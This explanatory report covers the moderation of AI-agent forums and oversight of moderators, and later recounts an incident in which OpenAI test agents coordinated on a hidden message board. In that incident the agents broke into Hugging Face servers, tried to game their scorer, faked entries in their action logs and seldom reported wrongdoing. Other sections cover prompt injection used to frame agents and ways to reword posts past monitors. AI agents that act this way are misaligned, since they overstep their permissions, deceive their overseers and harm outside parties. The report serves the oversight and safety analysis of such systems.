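The fines probably worked because the models tried to maximise profit and saw their profits in every round. An agent promoting an exchange on a scammer's instructions might never see a fine. The companies also couldn't close and reopen under new names, so the experiment avoided the identity problem that makes bans so weak on Moltbook.

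It's unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. In every round, the models also read a notice giving their status, the penalties they faced and how to recover, and the researchers didn't test that notice without fines. They also measured collusion with much the same signals that the program punished, so the companies may partly have learned to collude in ways the program didn't detect. The 16% fall in total profits doesn't rule this out, because some of it was the fines.

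### Warnings and reminders

A warning is milder than a ban and doesn't silence anyone. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) compared the two on a simulated social network where a language model played users with different personalities. In each of five pairs of simulations, one ran without moderation and the other had a moderator that responded to toxic posts.

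The strictest policy banned an agent after its second toxic post. This cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all posts and comments, many of them harmless. Deleting 45% of posts at random would have cut toxicity by about 45%, so the bans were only slightly better than random deletion. A policy that waited for the ninth toxic post removed 4% of the content but reduced toxicity by only 4% to 7% in the reported runs.

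Warnings written for the individual agent reduced toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of the five simulations and had no effect in the fifth. They caused no loss of content. A standard warning did worse, with effects ranging from a 6% fall in toxicity to a 5% rise. The agents were imitating people, so agents with a commercial aim might respond differently. The simulated bans were more effective than real ones would be, because banned agents couldn't open new accounts.

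A reminder could work before an agent does anything wrong. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026), an essay on whistleblowing and "civic reminders", cites an OpenAI finding about the agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. Adding ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Krishnan cautions that we can't tell from this whether the agents "still wanted to". Because the software and instructions were added together, the finding also doesn't show what a written reminder would achieve alone.

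In the market experiment, by contrast, a written rule did little when breaking it was profitable. With the ban in its prompt, GPT-5 Mini colluded more and Grok-4 Fast colluded less. Each pairing had only 15 simulations, so some of that difference could be chance. A reminder may help most when an agent has no strong reason to break the rule, as when an honest agent is about to repost a scam.

Moltbook could test this easily because its agents regularly fetch instructions from its server. It could randomly choose half of the owners, add a reminder to the instructions their agents fetch, and compare those agents' posts with everyone else's. Choosing by owner would prevent the reminder from spreading to the other group through agents with the same owner.

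### Paying agents to report each other

Agents may see misconduct that a moderator can't, such as a private message proposing a scam. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying a bounty to an agent whose report proves correct. They also suggest adapting the leniency that competition authorities offer to companies in price-fixing cartels. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do.

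Leniency can't turn agents against each other if they all belong to one operator, though, because the operator gains nothing by letting one agent expose the other 87. The operator could even profit by having one agent break a rule and another report it, if the bounty was worth more than the lost account. With accounts at $0.10, a $0.20 bounty would be enough.

Agents with different owners may not report each other either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment that develops while agents are working may be correlated across copies of a model. Whatever led one agent to break a rule may therefore also have affected the copy that should report it. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent may take part in collusion without recognizing it as wrongdoing, and that colluding agents may learn to punish those who report them. A platform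 can reduce the risk of retaliation by keeping reporters' identities confidential.

### When the penalty hits the wrong agent

Banning a harmless agent hurts its operator, who may have spent months building up the account or may use it to answer customers. It also hurts other members who relied on the agent's posts. Fear of wrongful penalties can also change how agents behave even if they are never penalised. For example, an operator might tell its agent not to warn others about malicious code, in case the moderator mistakes the warning for an attack.

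Bans can cost honest operators more than scammers. Suppose an established account is worth $20 to an honest operator, and the moderator wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. If every flag leads to a ban, the operator loses an average of $1.00 per post. A scammer whose accounts cost $0.10 each loses an average of only $0.08 per post, even if the moderator flags 80% of scam posts.

A platform could reduce wrongful bans by deleting each flagged post but banning an agent only after three flags in ten posts. If the moderator's mistakes were independent, an honest agent would have about a 1% chance of being banned over ten posts. The mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because the moderator may repeatedly misjudge an agent with an unusual style. The rule is also too lenient toward scammers, who can abandon each account after two flags. It therefore suits established accounts better than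 new ones.

Banning all of an owner's agents makes a mistaken ban much more damaging, since one misread post can remove 88 agents. Sharing ban lists between forums would also spread the damage. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. An operator wrongly banned by one forum might then have to persuade each of the others separately.

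Agents could also file false reports to hurt their rivals. Suppose a platform pays $1 for every report it upholds and mistakenly upholds 5% of false ones. A false report then earns an average of $0.05, or $0.30 if getting a competitor banned is worth another $5 to the reporter. The platform could require a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the report is rejected, but in this example the deposit would have to exceed about $0.32 to make false reports unprofitable. Honest agents might then stop reporting anything they weren't sure about.

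A rival could get an agent suspended without lying. It could post a prompt injection that makes the agent publish spam, then report the spam. The platform would have good reason to suspend the agent, since it might obey the next injection too. But the suspension should end once the operator has fixed the problem, and the platform should keep the incident off the agent's permanent record if it can confirm from the logs that somebody else's text caused it.

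## When should a human decide, and who checks the moderator?

If an agent is suspended for publishing spam because of somebody else's prompt injection, a person may have to read its logs and lift the suspension. A busy platform can't have people review every case that closely, so it needs a rule for choosing which cases they review and a way to check whether the moderator is right about the others.

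### A rule with two thresholds

The usual rule has two thresholds. The moderator estimates the probability that a post is harmful, acts alone if the estimate is above the upper threshold, and leaves the post up if it is below the lower one. It refers everything in between to a person.

The right thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *M* the cost of leaving a harmful post up, *W* the cost of penalising a harmless one, and *R* the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, a review is cheaper than leaving the post up when *pM* > *R*, and cheaper than an automatic penalty when (1 − *p*)*W* > *R*. The platform should therefore refer a post when

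*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*W*.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumes a base wage of $20 an hour for moderators, so a three-minute review costs $1. The other costs in the table are invented.

| Suspected offence and penalty | Cost if missed | Cost if wrongly penalised | Leave up below | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke, deletion | $2 | $2 | 50% | 50% |
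| Disguised advertisement, deletion | $20 | $5 | 5% | 80% |
| Password theft, permanent ban | $500 | $20 | 0.2% | 95% |

The two thresholds for the rude joke are the same, so it is never worth reviewing. A suspected password theft is worth reviewing even when it is 99% likely to be harmless. Real reviewers make mistakes, so their reviews are less valuable and the thresholds are closer together.

### Why stated confidence needs calibration

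A platform can't rely on the model's own estimate of *p*. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo pick the better of two chatbot answers and state its confidence. It agreed with the human label 72% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, usually too high.

Its confidence also barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, the right verdict had the higher confidence only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. A platform can raise its threshold if every score is too high, but that does little when right and wrong verdicts get similar scores.

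Jung and colleagues therefore estimate confidence with a method they call Simulated Annotators. They show the model five judgments by one human annotator, ask it to judge the new case, and repeat this with examples from four other annotators. The confidence in an answer is the average probability the model gives it across the five runs. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.85, the confidence is 0.76. This method cut the average gap to under 10 points, and right verdicts now received higher confidence than wrong ones 72% of the time.

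They then choose the threshold using a calibration set of about 500 human-labelled cases. They start with a threshold near 1 and lower it in steps. At each step, they count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold and calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate at 90% confidence. They keep the last threshold before that limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. If the model disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 cases above the threshold, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. If the model disagrees on 20 of the 250 cases above the new threshold, the upper limit is about 11% and the search ends.

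The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the model agrees with the human majority on at least a share 1 − *α* of the cases it decides. Here *α* is the target disagreement rate and *δ* is the accepted risk of a bad calibration set. When Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 90% agreement target and *δ* at 10%, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 Turbo whenever it gave its answer a probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits.

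To meet the guarantee, the system left 44% of the cases undecided. At that rate, a forum with 100,000 posts a day would refer 44,000 of them to people. The real share should be lower, since most posts are easier to judge than two similar summaries. But a platform that fixes its error rate can't also choose its workload, because the quality of the confidence scores determines how many cases go to people.

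An overall agreement target is also nearly useless where harm is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a moderator that clears everything agrees with people 99% of the time. The platform needs separate targets for removals and clearances, and the target for clearances has to be much stricter. For example, it might want at most 0.1% of cleared posts to be harmful. If people check 500 cleared posts and find none harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share is still 0.46%. They would have to check about 2,300 and find none harmful to lower that limit to 0.1%.

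### How agents can break the guarantee

The method needs confidence scores that rank the safer verdicts first. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that agreement with people doesn't always rise with confidence, even with Simulated Annotators. If many of the highly confident verdicts are wrong, the search can end early and leave people to decide most of the cases. Jin and colleagues trained a separate network to rank the verdicts, and its rankings met the agreement targets more often.

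The other main assumption is that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The guarantee still held more than 90% of the time, but those answers weren't written to get past the judge.

Authors on a forum can reword their posts until the moderator classifies them as harmless with high confidence, so reviewers never see them. The old calibration set contains no such posts, so recalculating the threshold from it would give the same result. The platform has to label a fresh random sample, including posts that the moderator classified with high confidence.

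### A hundred hours a day

If a forum refers 2% of its 100,000 daily posts to people and each review takes three minutes, that is 100 hours of review a day. If each reviewer spends six hours of a shift reviewing, the forum needs 17 reviewers on duty every day and about 24 on the payroll.

Three minutes may be too little time. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), people reported illegal posts with an AI assistant's help, and the median decision took 3.4 to 3.9 minutes. Checking an agent's work takes longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they noticed a hidden flaw, including time spent fixing it.

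| Cases sent to people | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of posts | 2,000 | 3 | 100 |
| 2% of posts, at the slower reporting pace | 2,000 | 3.9 | 131 |
| Every flag from a moderator with a 5% false positive rate | 5,750 | 3 | 288 |
| 2% of cases, with an agent's work to check | 2,000 | 10.8 | 360 |

### Uncertain cases and dangerous ones

A platform with only 100 hours of human review has to choose which posts to send to reviewers first. If it starts with the posts its AI moderator is least sure about, reviewers will see a sarcastic remark with a 50% chance of breaking the rules before an offer of free Claude access that the moderator thinks is 10% likely to be a scam. If it starts with the posts that could do the most harm, they will see the offer first.

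Uncertain cases are often hard for people too. *Trust or Escalate* found that an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the models decided, but only 82% on cases the models declined to decide. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after asking 1,854 Americans and six reasoning models which post in each pair was more likely to break a content policy. So a single reviewer's verdict on a referred post may be little better than another reviewer's opposite verdict. For a permanent ban, the platform could require two reviewers to agree, which would double the work on those cases.

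Severity is the better basis for allocating human reviewers' limited time, because a wrong decision about a rude joke does little damage. A platform can rank posts by multiplying the probability of harm, the damage per reader and the expected number of readers. If each post will have 200 readers, a remark with a 50% chance of doing one cent of damage to each has an expected cost of $1. An offer with a 10% chance of doing $5 of damage to each has an expected cost of $100.

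Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar queue for Twitter. They had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022, 0.29% of which were hateful. No classifier they tested could remove hateful tweets reliably without also removing many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers could find that half by reading only those tweets. They would still read about 22 tweets for each hateful one.

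The simulated reviewers started with tweets that combined a high score with many early reactions. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, reviewing in this order would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still up. Twitter's actual moderation did not seem to depend on severity, since tweets that threatened or called for violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets.

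These tweets came from people, not agents. Ranking by severity also depends on the moderator correctly identifying the kind of harm. If it classifies a scam as a product tip, the scam goes to the bottom of the queue.

### Holding a post while it waits

Even a perfectly ordered queue can be too slow. On Moltbook, the first comment typically arrives within a minute, and an agent that has sent its passwords to a stranger can't get them back. When a post could cause harm like this, the platform can hide it until a person has reviewed it. Delaying an honest author's post by mistake does less harm than clearing one that may cause other members to lose their accounts.

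The platform has to decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews the post in time. Releasing it automatically would let an attacker get a post published just by waiting, while keeping it hidden indefinitely would in effect delete it without anyone having decided to. The platform could instead publish the post with only the suspicious web address or command hidden.

Holds also give attackers a reason to flood the queue. Suppose five reviewers are on duty around the clock and together handle 100 posts an hour, while 83 arrive. An operator with 88 new agents could add 264 borderline posts in a day within Moltbook's posting limits. With spare capacity for only 17 posts an hour, the reviewers would need about 16 hours to clear them, and honest authors in the queue would wait longer. A cap on pending posts per owner would help if the platform knows which agents share an owner.

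Coding agents already work under a version of this rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent needs a person's approval for further actions.

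### People defer to the machine

Referring a case to a person helps only if the person judges it independently. Sekwenz and colleagues tested this with 450 people recruited online, who each looked for illegal posts in a feed of twelve and chose the German legal provision that applied. Some saw one provision suggested by an AI assistant, with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several provisions. The experimenters made the assistant wrong on one of the two illegal posts.

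| Assistance | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

By these figures, a single suggestion improves results overall only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. A moderator refers the cases it is unsure about, so it will probably be right less often on those. The platform should therefore show reviewers the arguments without the verdict. But the participants were not trained moderators, and the small difference when the AI was right could be due to chance.

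*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports the same design. In its experiments, people checked the accuracy of sentences written by AI. Giving people the cases on which the AI was less confident produced better results than using people or the AI alone. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its label and confidence score, but not when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

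Professional reviewers also defer to AI judges. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five reviewers at a company who checked AI-generated product advertisements while able to see an AI judge's findings. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, but only 46% were correct according to labels from reviewers who couldn't see the findings. Some of the gap may be real flaws that the second group missed, and the teams were small.

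Convenience also affects reviewers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers can confirm a ban with one click but have to write a paragraph to overturn it, they will confirm too many bans.

### Fatigue and false alarms

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code with an agent that asked permission for its actions. At one point the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests.

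The company was testing its own product, and the comparison doesn't show how often the classifier blocked safe commands. The testers were also trying to finish other work, whereas a forum's reviewers only review. Even so, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each post finishes the fiftieth after two and a half hours. According to Anthropic, users of the coding agent approve 97% of ordinary permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so people may consider a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

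False alarms make the problem worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises automation research in which false alarms often led people to stop using a warning system. Reviewers who have dismissed six false flags in a row have little reason to study the seventh. As a remedy for over-reliance, the paper lists having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation.

### Logs that nobody can read in full

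A person can review a post in minutes but may need months to read an agent's log. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, produced more than 40 million tokens of logs and describes manual inspection as infeasible. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, from the Hugging Face incident. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, Hall and Thompson report.

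Shorter pieces of an agent's work can also mislead people. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a flaw the automatic checks didn't detect. In one task, the code kept a customer's running balance but ignored refunds. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these flaws. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

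In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither would reveal the missing refunds, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal them immediately. A forum reviewer makes the same mistake by asking an agent whether its own log shows any problems.

Reviewers have too much to read, so they have to choose passages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some logs in full, the beginning and end of others, and the few turns before and after a suspicious moment. It also recommends looking at successful runs that were surprisingly short, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

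### Checking what the moderator settles alone

Neumann and colleagues note that on large platforms, people now mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. As a result, no human checks the moderator's confident verdicts, which are the great majority.

Random audits are the most direct check on those verdicts, but the reviewer must not see the moderator's label. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers checked automatic labels on 90 records of agents' work with the labels visible, and for 67 records confirmed all of them in one step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) used a blinded reviewer and 50 randomly chosen tasks, and the reviewer agreed with the automatic scores for agents' rule-breaking on all 50. A sample of that size still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6%.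 Ruling out 1% would take about 300 tasks without an error.

Random samples of cleared posts contain few harmful ones, so planted test cases are better for finding misses. The platform writes harmful posts, feeds them to the moderator without publishing them, and counts how many it catches. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but on a set Apollo had kept secret, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before.

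Such tests cover only attacks that the testers thought of, and a moderator may recognise an artificial post. Copies of real scams with altered details should be harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic. Giving planted cases to human reviewers too might keep them alert. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may not be real.

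A decision log makes all these checks easier. It should record the model's version and settings, each verdict's confidence score, the threshold, and the name of any human reviewer. The log can then expose careless reviewers, such as someone who agrees with the moderator 99% of the time after four seconds per case. Platforms may not want such records, though. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that careful monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against a company, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance.

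Appeals also find mistakes, but only wrongful penalties, because scammers have no reason to appeal when a moderator misses their scam. They also depend on the operator noticing the removal. Agents could instead overwhelm reviewers by appealing every removal automatically. If a platform removed all 5,750 flagged posts and each removal led to an appeal, people would need 288 hours a day to hear them. A platform could limit the number of open appeals per owner and review appeals of permanent bans first.

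A second model costs much less than a person and can check every verdict. The study of preventive care for agents used one alongside fixed rules, and people settled the disagreements. But both models can make the same mistake, so people still have to sample the cases on which the models agree.

### Where the checking can stop

If a second model checks the moderator, somebody has to check the second model, and a third model would need checking too. All three may also miss the same problems.

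For measuring errors, the chain of checkers can stop at answers that don't depend on anyone's judgment. The platform knows a planted post is a scam because it wrote the post, and it can also use planted posts to test its human auditors. Suppose the auditors find two harmful posts among 1,000 that the moderator cleared, but catch only ten of 20 scams the platform mixed in. The true number of harmful posts is then probably closer to four, assuming real scams are about as hard to spot as planted ones.

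Each layer can also be much smaller than the one below it. A moderator might judge 100,000 posts, and a second model might recheck 10,000 of them. People could then check 100 at random in five hours, and a senior reviewer could repeat ten of those checks in half an hour.

Some questions, such as whether a sarcastic post counts as an insult, have no established right answer to check a decision against. For these, the chain of review has to end with people who have the authority to decide and are accountable for the result. They can be fallible as long as members can challenge their decisions. Someone outside the platform should also be able to inspect the sampled decisions, since the platform has an interest in finding few mistakes.

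### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Platforms must also tell the person who appealed about the option of settling the dispute out of court.

This rule applies to complaints, so it doesn't stop a moderator from removing a post without human involvement. It also doesn't clearly require a person to examine each complaint afresh. An employee who approves an AI system's draft decisions might satisfy the wording, although the experiments on deference suggest that the employee would approve many wrong drafts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what happened and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity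 to act on it.

It isn't clear how far the rule covers agents' accounts. The Act defines a "recipient of the service" as a natural or legal person, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*. An agent is neither, so it has no right to complain on its own behalf. Its operator, a person or company, can be a recipient. If the operator dictated the post, the operator's right to complain seems fairly clear. If the agent wrote the post on a schedule and the operator never saw it, a platform could argue that the operator didn't provide it.

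That argument may not succeed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recounts how data protection authorities have rejected a similar one. The Dutch tax authority had used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, and it argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator still held it responsible. That case doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned a different law and a duty rather than a right. But Moltbook's terms make users responsible for whatever their agents do, so the site could hardly deny them the right to contest the removal of their agents' posts.

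## What happened when OpenAI's agents built their own message board?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had written rules for this community or given it a moderator, so the case tests whether agents restrain each other and how quickly their operator notices when they don't.

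Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions for the investigation, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

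### From a hacking test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

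On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software, and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

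The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't solve, and many sought Hugging Face's private data because it might show how the test was scored. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

### Why so many joined

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have helped only briefly. The share taking part had been about 20% until one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server.

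The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Most agents had reasons of their own for joining, apart from any peer pressure. An AI reviewer read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and labelled their motives, often several per agent. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, orders from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, hundreds of similar agents with the same problem mostly saw the same opportunity, but few would have known about it without the board.

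These agents were also far more responsive than those on Moltbook, where authors almost never return to a thread. Nearly 25,000 of their messages were to or from a named agent, and they shared tools and took orders. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Agents can evidently influence each other when they keep running and share a goal, but here the influence mostly led to more misconduct.

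### What HOLD, VETO and STOP regulated

The agents soon developed rules for working together. They used HOLD to ask others to pause, and VETO or STOP to call off an action. Some files and projects had an owner, and other agents were expected to leave them alone.

In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to upload it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should make changes. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

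The rules also failed. One agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Nineteen agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures by the end of July 13, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

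Nearly all of these rules protected the group's work from its own members, but they didn't protect Hugging Face. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board didn't prohibit using the credentials elsewhere. It apparently took this as permission to find out what they gave access to.

There was one clear exception. An agent with access to somebody's email account considered using it to request access to a Hugging Face user's private data set, and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that issued the veto had itself found the credentials that the group was using to break into Hugging Face's servers.

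The agents could state a limit, and other agents could respect it. But when members of a platform enforce rules, its operators still have to check what those rules protect, because counting vetoes would have made this community look well governed.

### One refusal and no reports

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. A second agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued to use stolen credentials.

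Other agents may also have refused. Up to 53 of the 533 didn't join, though some of those may simply have been busy. The agent known to have refused didn't stop any others, and nothing suggests that it tried.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. An agent that found a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent action on the message board, so its complaint went to the group that had probably caused the problem.

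The number is uncertain because an AI model did the searching, but even 60 would be under 5% of about 1,300 transcripts. A reporting button might have helped the agents that saw no route to a human, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, since those agents didn't look for another route and most agents never raised the question. A bounty for reporting misconduct would have the same problem.

### The judge that didn't exist

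Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. They could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an AI scorer, which OpenAI wasn't using, would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't obtained the string in the intended way.

This false belief influenced much of what the agents did next. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated answer and called agents that had seen it "poisoned". Large teams looked for ways to disguise a cheat as an honest solution, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents also added small faked entries to the records of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts.

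The imagined judge therefore deterred the simplest form of cheating, as a platform would hope, but the agents turned to a far more harmful one, partly because they had no good honest option. An audit can make earning a credential more attractive than faking one only if the applicant is able to earn it. An agent that honestly reported that its task was impossible would presumably have failed the test. Credit for well-supported reports of broken tasks would have given agents an honest alternative.

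The penalty the agents expected was also too final. A "poisoned" agent believed it had already lost its score and that further misconduct couldn't make things worse. Other agents used this to recruit volunteers for experiments that could end their runs. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it was poisoned and had no score left to lose, while the results would "save hundreds". The agent appears to have agreed. A forum creates the same problem if it permanently bans an agent for a minor offence but leaves it some way to act, such as a second account.

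The agents planned around the judge they expected and paid little attention to others. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. They also wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. They might have hidden more if they had expected a human investigator, because agents adapt to the judge they believe they face, even when that belief is wrong.

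### The alert on June 27

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Agents had used an earlier message board since May, and late that month an internal team saw some of the activity there, along with forbidden internet access.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
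| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the overloaded software service. Responders found that agents had administrator access to it. | OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and resumed tests on July 7. |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts. | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. |

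The June alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The tool worked and the case reached people, who found the message board but then made the wrong decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but a likely reason is that scanning a network doesn't look alarming during a hacking test. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other. It now plans to define who can pause a run and which behaviour requires escalation. The escalation rules a forum needs would have helped here too, because the responders had a serious warning but no clear instruction to stop.

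OpenAI's staff also didn't end the attack. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. Because so many other agents stopped at the same time as the coordinators, we can't tell from this case whether removing a few coordinators would stop such a group.

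The law may not have required OpenAI to report any of it to European regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but The Next Web points out that this duty starts when a model goes on the market, which the research model never did.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. This claim covers three systems, and the evidence for each is different.

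One is a set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym. That is believable, and Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a classifier that flags hacking would flag honest attempts too. The classifiers could have prevented the attack simply by blocking the test, so this doesn't show that they can distinguish a cheating agent from one doing its job.

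The standing instructions and software around the model are another safeguard. In OpenAI's later experiments, they reduced attacks on systems outside the task more than 100-fold. Some attacks might still occur when tens of thousands of agents run at once, as they did here.

The third is auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent can carry them out. OpenAI tested auto-review on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions.

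The test also replayed actions by agents that had never encountered the reviewer. A blocked agent might have tried something else, and on a shared board only one agent has to succeed, because it can post its method for the others. Suppose auto-review blocks 99% of attempts to break into a server, and 700 agents each try once. If its mistakes are independent, about seven attempts get through on average, and the chance that none does is less than one in a thousand.

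A large group of agents is easier to discover than a small one. A monitor that detected only 5% of the agents on the board would still have had a 93% chance of detecting at least one of the first 53, again assuming independent mistakes. OpenAI's safeguards are therefore more convincing as a way to discover such a group than as a way to block everything it tries.

### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

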